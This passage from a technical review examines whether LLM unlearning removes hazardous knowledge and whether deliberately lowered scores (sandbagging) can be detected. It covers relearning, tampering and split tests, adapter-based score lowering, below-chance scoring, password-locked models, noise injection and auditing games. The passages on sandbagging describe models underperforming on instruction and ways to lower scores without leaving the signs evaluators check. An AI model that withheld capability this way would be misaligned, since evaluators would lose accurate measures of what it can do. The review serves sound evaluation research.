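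Without the reference, we could infer very little from the 60 steps. A model that was never taught the material still knows English, the format of the questions and a good deal of general biology, so it might learn the answers in 65 steps, which would make the savings only 8%. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, name this lack of a baseline as the main problem with measuring relearning time.

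Savings can also understate what is left. An over-suppressed model starts below the never-taught level, so it must improve more to reach the same level. If it needed 500 steps, its savings would be −25%, although it might still hold some of the knowledge.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls retraining a modern language model without the forget set computationally infeasible. Most relearning tests therefore have no control model that was never taught the material, and researchers have tried to choose training text that would make recovery informative without one.

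### Three ways to retrain

The simplest test is to retrain the model on the forgotten facts. Any working model will learn them eventually, so only the speed of recovery compared with a reference counts as evidence.

Evaluators can also *retrain the model on other text* that does not contain the answers. If the answers come back, the text did not supply them directly. Text on a related subject might still help the model work some of them out. Unrelated text rules this out but is less likely to bring any answers back.

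A *split test* retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. If the facts in one group can't be inferred from those in the other, any recovery of the untrained facts must come from information already in the weights. Retraining on one group also has a good chance of undoing suppression of the other, because the unlearning method treated both groups alike.

### Recovery from other text

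In 2024 two teams showed how little other text it took to reverse the methods of the time. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, unlearned WMDP's hazardous material from Zephyr-7B and then retrained the model on general public information about the same subjects. They made sure that this text did not directly answer any test question. The model had to answer 70 questions without seeing the options, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10:

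| Unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Retraining restored between 83% and 85% of the lost points. The unlearning in these runs had changed only a small set of added weights, which Hu and colleagues found makes recovery easier. However, they saw similar recoveries when unlearning had changed all the weights. Some of the gain may be a return of fluency rather than knowledge. The one unlearned answer they print is barely readable, and a grader would presumably mark down such text whatever the model knew.

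In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model on strings of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the strings until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on strings that stopped at "Anthony", so the retraining text did not contain the pair. When the pair had occurred seven times per string in the original training, the retrained model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in 100% of tests. The figure was 23% with three occurrences and 0% with one. Unlearning had made both names improbable without removing the association between them.

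Recovery also depended on the kind of text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, a list of women's names did so in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%. Unrelated text can therefore produce a weak recovery even when related text would bring back everything.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used far less text. They compared two unlearning methods with DPO, a standard way of training a model to refuse requests. Zephyr's score on WMDP's biology questions was 64.4% before any of these treatments:

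| Method | After treatment | After 10 retain-set examples | After 5 forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

The retain set includes general biology, so "related but harmless" describes its examples more accurately than "unrelated", the term Łucki and colleagues use. Still, ten such passages cannot contain the answers to 1,273 questions. The RMU model regained 92% of the points it had lost, more than the refusal-trained model did, which undermines the claim that unlearning goes deeper than refusal.

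They also recovered the score without any training, by removing the directions associated with unlearning from the RMU model's activations. The model then scored 64.7%, slightly more than the original. Removing the directions left the weights unchanged, so the biology knowledge was almost certainly still in them.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes earlier explanations of why harmless text has this effect. It argues that the main driver is similar sentence structure and that a shared subject plays only a limited role. As a defence, the paper varies the uniform phrasing of the forget set before unlearning, and reports that this consistently suppresses recovery from harmless text, speeds up forgetting and does less harm to general usefulness. Hu and colleagues' results partly fit the sentence-structure explanation, because Japanese text ending in "Anthony" worked no better than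 gibberish.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a mechanism that could fit either explanation. Training on one text also changes the model's predictions for other texts, and the effect is larger when the predictions for both texts depend on the weights in similar ways. Training on text close enough to the forgotten material could therefore raise the probability of the forgotten answers, even if the text doesn't contain them. This account covers gradient ascent and NPO but not RMU.

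Resistance to retraining on harmless text would benefit a company that lets customers retrain its model on their own documents. But it is weak evidence that the capability was removed, because a method designed to withstand one kind of retraining may fail against another.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger start from a definition of removal. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and that someone had trained and unlearned a model in that world in the same way. If unlearning removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols,

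I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one tells us about the other. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Nobody can measure this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a split test. They used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, WMDP questions and invented birthdays. They cut the WMDP set from 3,260 questions to 785 to remove overlap and make the facts independent. For each set, they unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on another 157.

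The three methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell by at most 5%. Deeb and Roger then retrained the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, and divided the unlearned model's accuracy on facts left out of the retraining by the original model's. This recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of facts from pre-training.

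This rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed would still have a rate of 36%. If the unlearned model scored 62%, its rate would be 89%, but only 82% of the score above chance would have returned. The correction lowers the rate but does not change the conclusion that most of the knowledge survived.

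The original Llama had never seen the invented birthdays, so it could serve as a control that was never taught them. Learning some of the birthdays hardly helped it with the rest. After training on some, it scored at most 31.2% on the others, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of that difference is probably luck, because 31.2% was the best result from many training settings.

Deeb and Roger also built a model that they knew contained hidden birthdays. They trained only the lower half of its layers until it knew 98% of the birthdays, then froze those layers and made the model unlearn some of them by changing only the upper half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and 82% on those to be kept. The split test brought the forgotten ones back to 83%, level with the kept ones, so the unlearning had removed hardly anything specific to them.

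With ordinary unlearning, though, the models did not recover most of the birthdays. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model answers nearly every birthday question, this is about what the never-taught control would achieve. Only RMU still had a high rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in brief extra training are stored more superficially in the model and are easier to remove than facts from pre-training.

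This complicates much of the evidence in earlier sections. TOFU and the experiments by Yang and Yeung and by Kaleem all use facts that researchers taught to a finished model, because a never-taught reference model takes little compute to make only for such facts. If Deeb and Roger are right, the best-controlled experiments study the facts that are easiest to remove, and will make unlearning look better than it is. But their evidence comes from one set of invented facts, and the result was fragile. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the split test did recover the information. It no longer did so once they removed the duplicates.

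The split test also does not suit skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent halves. It could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts would then not expose the others.

### Tampering tests as a guide to what prompts can reveal

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared relearning with other ways of recovering knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved each model at eight stages. With one model that other researchers had released, this gave 65. On each they tried five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model, by disturbing its activations, pruning it or training it further. The table shows the best version of each method, with scores on WMDP's biology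 questions:

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
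| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

After representation rerouting, tampering raised the model's score by 40 points, but the best prompt attack raised it by only two, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that the method had removed the knowledge. Further training was the most effective kind of tampering, and no run used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. Only TAR resisted, and its conversation score suggests that the model was too damaged to be useful.

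Che and colleagues had no control model that had never been taught the material, and some of their training text came from the forget set. But a single step of training on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step seems unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of different questions.

They also tested whether tampering can predict the success of prompts that nobody has tried. The better of two kinds of further training recovered at least as much capability as the most successful of the five prompt attacks in 64 of the 65 models. In 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat separate prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Tampering results also improved predictions of how well the most successful prompt attack would do, raising the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77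 to 0.83.

For a company that keeps its weights private, the result of brief further training is therefore a cautious estimate of what users might extract with prompts. This relationship is an empirical pattern and has exceptions. The 65 models all descend from one Llama model, and many come from the same training run, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. The gain from 0.77 to 0.83 is also modest.

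### Do the tests teach the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that relearning and prompt attacks may put knowledge into the model instead of uncovering it. They direct part of this objection at a prompt attack that Łucki and colleagues used, in which a computer searches for a string of 100 tokens that restores the forgotten answers when placed before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry

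100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Specifying the right answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so an answer key for 55% of about 1,300 such questions takes 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits. In principle, the string could be such a key.

In practice, this is unlikely. Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on only six questions, so they did not fit it directly to the answers to the others. Feng and colleagues support their case with an experiment on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. They trained a copy until it had memorised the biology test, used seven questions to optimise a string on that copy, and then gave the string to the ordinary model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string injected knowledge, but it may instead have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew or choose among lettered options. To separate these explanations, they would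 need a string optimised on a model that had not memorised the test.

Their evidence that verdicts depend on the task is stronger. With the string from the attack on Zephyr, the RMU model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when it had to write out its answer. After further training, unlearned models regained nearly all their accuracy when judged by letters, but not when judged by the probability of each answer's wording, especially after NPO. Hu and colleagues had similarly found that relearning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its sentence completions.

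Feng and colleagues also found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the relearning text had the same format as the unlearning text. An evaluator who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning may therefore see a slow recovery only because the formats differ.

The remaining objection is that accidental patterns may connect the training and test questions. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known any of the answers, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The questions must therefore share some pattern. For example, the right option might tend to be the longest. There are ten questions about each author, so the experiment is a fair test of this only if each author's questions are all used for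 training or all used for testing.

Retraining a model on the forgotten facts may simply teach it those facts again, so the result has to be compared with that of a model that was never taught them. Retraining on a tiny amount of other text largely avoids this problem, as with the ten passages used by Łucki and colleagues. Feng and colleagues treat a recovery to 62.4% as another example of retraining on other text, but that figure comes from retraining on five examples from the forget set. The correct figure for the retain set is 61.6%, which supports their argument equally well.

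The split test avoids direct teaching but is the most exposed to accidental patterns, since its training and test questions come from the same source. The Phi-1.5 experiment is in effect a split test on a never-taught model, and the model appeared to recover knowledge it never had. Deeb and Roger's set of birthdays passed the same check. They had no such check for their other three sets of facts, so the claim that the training and test questions are independent rests on how they chose them. Accidental patterns would have to be very strong to lift a model without the knowledge almost to the level of the original, so the 88% probably overstates how much knowledge was left but still reflects some that was.

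All three designs still depend on the task. Deeb and Roger used plain text for unlearning but only multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so they do not show that the model could again explain the facts in its own words. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats and limiting how much information a test may put into the model. Both would help, but the never-taught control more directly addresses the concern that the test itself teaches the model, because the control is exposed to the same teaching.

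### When relearning is slow

Models that never saw the material should learn it slowly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) supports this with models trained from scratch on data without text about biological threats. These models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much training as models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand. They could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

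To the extent that the filter worked, these models are never-taught references, so their resistance indicates how large the first term in the savings formula might be for real hazardous knowledge. Compared with the 16 steps in Che and colleagues' study, 10,000 steps would imply savings above 99%. This indicates only the rough scale, because the models, the training text and the amount of text per step all differ.

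Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to make unlearned models relearn slowly. They first found that a few steps of further training reversed even a seemingly ideal form of unlearning, in which a model that has the knowledge learns to imitate the outputs of a model that was never taught it. They then used *distillation*, training a new model with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned model. The new model acquired the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones.

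Training a new model from random weights takes a lot of computation, so the UNDO method instead damages the unlearned model with random noise and repairs it by distillation. More noise requires more computation but gives more resistance to retraining. At its strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO withstood retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% of the computation. It also reportedly made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

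The imitation experiment is a problem for judging unlearning by outputs alone, because a model can learn to answer like one that was never taught the material and still recover that material after a few steps of training.

### Absence or distance?

The filtered and distilled models may relearn slowly because their weights contain nothing about the subject, or because their weights are far from any setting that produces the answers. UNDO cannot distinguish between these explanations, since adding noise both destroys information and moves the weights further from where they started.

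However, the distance between two models' weights doesn't show whether one lacks information that the other has. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with the weights that connect to them, produces a model that gives exactly the same answers. Its weights differ greatly from the original's when compared position by position, but it has lost nothing. A reference model that was never taught the facts may also have weights very close to those of the model that learned them, if both were made from the same base model. Deeb and Roger define absence by whether the weights depend on the answer, regardless of how far they have moved.

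Relearning can also be slow because something obstructs training. RepNoise, one of the methods in Che and colleagues' table, aims to make further training on harmful text ineffective. When Deeb and Roger searched a wider range of training settings, they recovered accuracy as high as the original model reached after the same retraining. The knowledge was still there, but a tester who tried only one setting might have reported that it had been removed.

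A second control can detect some of these cases. Suppose an unlearned model needs 380 steps to relearn the forgotten facts and the never-taught reference needs 400, a saving of only 5%. The tester then teaches both models new facts of equal difficulty. If the reference again needs 400 steps but the unlearned model needs 700, the unlearned model now learns more slowly in general. Compared with its own speed on new facts, it saved (700 − 380)/700 = 46% on the forgotten ones, which suggests that some knowledge remains. Kaleem's relearning test included this kind of control. Such a control would not detect an obstacle that affects only the forgotten subject.

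If a model relearns the knowledge faster than a model that was never taught it, that is good evidence that the knowledge survived. A successful split test that uses the never-taught model as a control is even better evidence. Slow recovery shows only that the training settings tried did not bring the knowledge back quickly. A developer who plans to release a model's weights may still value slow recovery, because a delay of thousands of training steps makes misuse harder whether the knowledge is absent or merely hard to reach. But that benefit lasts only until somebody finds a faster way to retrain the model.

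## Can a deliberately lowered score be told from a real loss?

A model can also score low by withholding a capability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A low score on a test of dangerous capability is reassuring only if nobody trained or told the model to score low.

A lowered score does not by itself show that anyone meant to deceive. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that shallow unlearning could accidentally cause hidden underperformance. Training a model not to refuse requests could do the same, if the model gives poor answers instead of refusing openly. A change in a model's default answer can also look like a decline, as it did when GPT-4 was tested on prime numbers. Evaluators therefore have to look at how a model fails as well as how often.

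### Comparing a lowered model with a weaker one

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with a deliberately lowered score fails in the same way as a naturally weaker model. They assembled 1,985 questions, divided about equally among mathematics, programming, multiple-choice reasoning and tool use, where the model has to write a correctly formatted call to another program. Six open models answered every question at two levels of randomness, producing twelve sets of answers. The researchers used item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty from these answers. Twelve sets are few for this method, so they used the estimates only to sort questions into easy, medium and hard, and left out those whose difficulty they could not estimate.

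They lowered the score of Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, and used the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from the same family as the weaker reference. They then made three comparisons:

- *Total score*: can the lowered model reach a score chosen in advance?
- *Difficulty profile*: does it fail the same mix of easy and hard questions as the weaker model?
- *Pattern of errors*: on questions that the original model answers correctly, does it make the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker model?

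To lower the score, Gan and colleagues trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, on the weaker model's answers. They could then vary its strength α:

weights in use = original weights + α · adapter

At strength α = 0 the model is unchanged, at α = 1 the adapter works as trained, and higher values exaggerate its effect. The researchers measured the model's score at several strengths on half of the questions, estimated the strength needed for a target score, and tested that strength on the other half. On multiple-choice reasoning, they aimed for 71.1% and got 72.2%, then aimed for 53.3% and got 55.9%. The average miss was 1.9 percentage points, though from only two targets. Simpler methods gave much less control. When told to get a certain share of the questions right, the same model still scored about 90%.

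A precise total did not bring a natural difficulty profile with it. The table compares the models on multiple-choice reasoning, with the adapter set so that the lowered model scored about the same as the weaker one:

| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 62.1% |
| Lowered | 75.3% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 41.4% |
| Naturally weaker | 73.4% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 15.2% |

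The lowered model lost too few hard questions and too many easy ones to match the weaker model. The difference on hard questions is much too large to be chance, but the 5-point difference on easy questions could be chance, because the lowered model's figure comes from only about 55 questions. The difference on hard questions is probably exaggerated, because the weaker model supplied two of the twelve sets of answers used to estimate difficulty, which made any question it failed more likely to count as hard.

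### Errors that favour one letter

The errors gave a clearer sign. When the two models' scores matched, the lowered model's most common letter, D, had a 46% share, while the weaker model's most common letter had 27%. As Gan and colleagues lowered the score further, the share of D rose, until up to 97% of the new errors were D. The score was then 23.7%, the share of questions whose right answer is D. Two Llama models treated the same way settled on A instead. None of the models used to estimate difficulty gave any letter more than 30% of the time.

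Reading the answers one by one would not have distinguished the model with the deliberately lowered score from the weaker model. Two people sorted 740 outputs by type of mistake, such as a miscalculation or a misunderstanding of the question, without knowing which model had produced them. On reasoning questions, the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both models.

To see what the adapter had done, the researchers examined the score that the model computes for each letter before converting the scores into probabilities. At a moderate strength, the adapter raised the score of D by 1.14 on average and moved the other letters' scores by at most 0.4. An increase of 1.14 multiplies a letter's odds against each of the others by about 3.1 (e^1.14), which changes the answer only if the model was fairly undecided. The original model's first choice had led its second by an average of 1.07 where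 the answer changed and 4.99 where it stayed the same.

They then tried to recover the lost accuracy. They estimated the average change in each of the four letters' scores on half of the questions and subtracted it from that letter's scores on the other half. At a high adapter strength, this raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2%, compared with 89.4% for the original model. The paper reports this as 52% of the lost accuracy, but these figures give 56%. For another adapter, which they trained with a different teacher and different data, the correction recovered 59%.

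Four numbers can't contain the answers to more than 200 questions, so the model must still have had the knowledge behind the recovered answers, and at least half of the apparent loss was a preference for D. The remaining loss may be real, or it may come from a distortion that varies between questions, which a constant correction can't undo.

These signs don't show that someone lowered the score on purpose. The reference model was always weak, but a damaged model has lost a capability and may also fail in unnatural ways. Llama 3.2 3B probably did so on MMLU without one of its attention heads. Whatever its cause, a strong preference for one answer letter is good evidence that the score understates what the model knows.

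### Where the errors look natural

On tool use, by contrast, the lowered model's errors resembled the weaker model's. A call to a program consists of a name and several arguments, so the adapter could not lower the score by favouring one letter. On calls that the original model gets right, Gan and colleagues found that 95% of the lowered model's faulty arguments had a wrong value and 5% were missing, compared with 89% and 11% for the weaker model. The two models' difficulty profiles were also similar. The adapter hit its target scores less precisely on tool use, missing by 7 points on average.

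A deliberately lowered score can therefore pass all three comparisons. Natural-looking errors are consistent with a real weakness, but they don't rule out withholding. This result comes from one family of models. A repeat with Llama was inconclusive because the weaker Llama model could hardly use tools, scoring 5.4%.

A single adapter setting also lowered performance unevenly across tests. The researchers chose the strength that cut the reasoning score to 60% of its original level, then used the same strength on two public benchmarks, one on tool use and one on programming. The model scored 17.4 and 11.1 points above the 60% target. An evaluator might notice that such a model does suspiciously well on tests its developer did not have in mind, but naturally weak models also have uneven strengths. The study does not report how the weaker reference scored on these two benchmarks.

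### Judging a model by its own pattern of answers

If no weaker reference is available, evaluators can check whether a model's right and wrong answers are consistent with a single level of ability. Failing easy questions while passing hard ones is improbable at any level. Psychologists use *person-fit statistics* to measure how improbable a pattern of answers is, and treat extreme values as possible signs of cheating or carelessness.

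Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this on a benchmark of harmful requests, where a refusal counts as the right answer. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so the instruction distorted a score for safe behaviour rather than capability. In some runs the instruction applied to every question, and in others only to one category of harm or to prompts with a trigger phrase. At a threshold chosen to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the test caught 80 to 100% of the selective cases, depending on the wording, but only 35% of the cases where the instruction applied to every question.

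A change that affects all questions alike resembles an ordinary difference in ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of such cases by comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate. That works only if someone measured the model before the distortion began, and a real change in the model could produce the same shift. They tested only models that they had instructed to distort their results, not models trained to do so.

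### Scores below chance

A very low score can be stronger evidence of deliberate failure than any of these patterns. If someone who claims to have lost their memory takes a test with two options per question, they should get about half the answers right by guessing. If they get far fewer right, they probably know the answers and are avoiding them. Clinicians have used this reasoning for decades to detect people who feign symptoms.

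For a language model, we have to allow for a preference for certain letters. Let p be the share of questions for which a given letter is the right answer, and q the share of the model's answers that are that letter. If the model's choices are unrelated to the answer key, its expected score is

p(A)·q(A) + p(B)·q(B) + p(C)·q(C) + p(D)·q(D)

If a model ignores the right answers, its expected score is a weighted average of the four letters' shares of the answer key, so it can't be lower than the smallest share. On the reasoning questions used by Gan and colleagues, D was the rarest right answer, at 23.7%. A model that always answers D should score 23.7%, and any other strategy that ignores the right answers should score at least that much.

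The researchers told two commercial models to answer a certain percentage of 250 reasoning questions correctly. These are the scores they measured:

| Percentage requested | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested |

A score of 1.2% is 3 right answers out of 250. A strategy unrelated to the answer key should average at least 23.7%, or about 59 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 6.7, so 3 is more than eight standard deviations below that. Claude's score of 22.4% is also below 23.7%, but only by half a standard deviation, which could easily be chance.

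A score of 1.2% is therefore evidence of high capability, because the model must have used the right answer to avoid it. The score does not show who wanted a low score or why. In this experiment, we know the reason because the instruction was in the prompt.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the model has to answer the questions. The Llama model that scored 1.0% after unlearning with LLMU mostly did not, although Gan and colleagues instructed the models always to return a complete answer in the required format. Second, no superficial clue may reveal the right answers. If the right option were usually the longest, a model that avoided long options would score below chance without knowing the subject. But such a clue could explain a score of 1.2% only if it identified nearly every right answer.

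A score at or above chance does not show that a model is honest. In the preregistered study *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it mostly by choosing E or F, which together made up 58% of its answers. Its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions whose right answer was E.

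The two models that ignored the instruction to underperform could still avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, their scores fell as low as 2.4%. Larger models may respond differently to an instruction to underperform, as the results for Claude and Gemini suggest.

A prompt can also lower a score without leaving either sign. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer like a beginner who often gets things wrong, it scored 32.0%, compared with about 97.6% under other instructions. The lower score was still above chance, and the answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters. Someone who knows which output patterns an evaluator checks may be able to lower a score without producing them.

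### Bringing withheld capability back

Evaluators can also try to make the model show what it can do. In the early experiments, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024) trained *password-locked models* to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers could use the password to measure a model's true capability, then check how much of that capability they recovered without the password.

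Further training was usually effective at restoring the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of it. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice letter contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem also tended to restore performance on others, even when they had different passwords.

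When the researchers had no good demonstrations, they let the model try problems and rewarded correct answers. This recovered most of the programming ability. It worked poorly for mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock is a simple rule added by training, and that capabilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

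Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to a model's weights instead of using demonstrations. Noise normally lowers a model's score. In a model that withholds a capability, the noise may disrupt the withholding first, so the score rises before it falls. They measured the rise with an improvement ratio, the best score with noise divided by the score without it.

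Llama 8B had a ratio of 1.18 on WMDP when told to do badly and 1.07 when it answered normally. For Phi-3-medium on school science questions, the ratios were 10.3 and 1.03 respectively. Mistral Large was not told to underperform, but it was given a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It scored 66.6% on 30 problems, and two versions of the model with added noise scored 100%.

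Part of this contrast comes from the difference in starting scores. A model that normally scores 90% cannot have a ratio above 1.11, while one that starts at 10% can improve tenfold. Tice and colleagues also took the best result across many noise strengths and random draws, which favours lucky results. A naturally weak model with the same low starting score would have been a fairer control than a strong model answering normally.

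### How well auditors did

The auditing games that Taylor and colleagues ran, led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested these methods against an opponent. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were withholding capability and on which tasks. Two of them were:

- Cedar, a 70-billion-weight Llama model, imitated an 8-billion-weight one on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password.
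- Oak, made from the same large model, underperformed only on hacking challenges.

The three harmless models were included to cause false alarms. One switched languages while reasoning, one overused double negatives, and one, called Yew, was the small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours and could read the answers, vary the prompts and use probes for deception, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model because the red team had trained it to reproduce a real weaker model's probabilities. The probes gave high readings for Cedar, but the double negatives also set them off, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough.

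In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It classified two of the five models correctly. Training Cedar on one correct demonstration raised its scores on many tasks, which revealed that it was withholding capability. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The gain from training can therefore greatly overstate how much a model was withholding.

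Training also improved models that were not withholding performance. One harmless model gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and so did the trusted reference model on a reasoning test. Recovery was therefore easier than detection, because training always restored the withheld performance, but a rise in the score did not show that the model had been withholding it. Noise did worse when the researchers retested it on Cedar and Oak, with an improvement ratio that averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they did not.

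These results come from one blue team under time pressure and a red team that directly trained models to underperform, so they don't give a general detection rate. In an easier practice game, the blue team caught one of two deliberately underperforming models and raised no false alarms.

The games also left out models with a real loss. The rules did not allow a harmless model's score to fall more than 5 points below its original level on the tasks in the game, because Taylor and colleagues knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had lost a capability. For now, they advise developers to train a model on correct demonstrations of the test before measuring its capability. If training raises the score, an evaluator can use the higher score without deciding why the first one was low. If it does not, the capability may be gone, or the demonstrations may have failed to bring it out.
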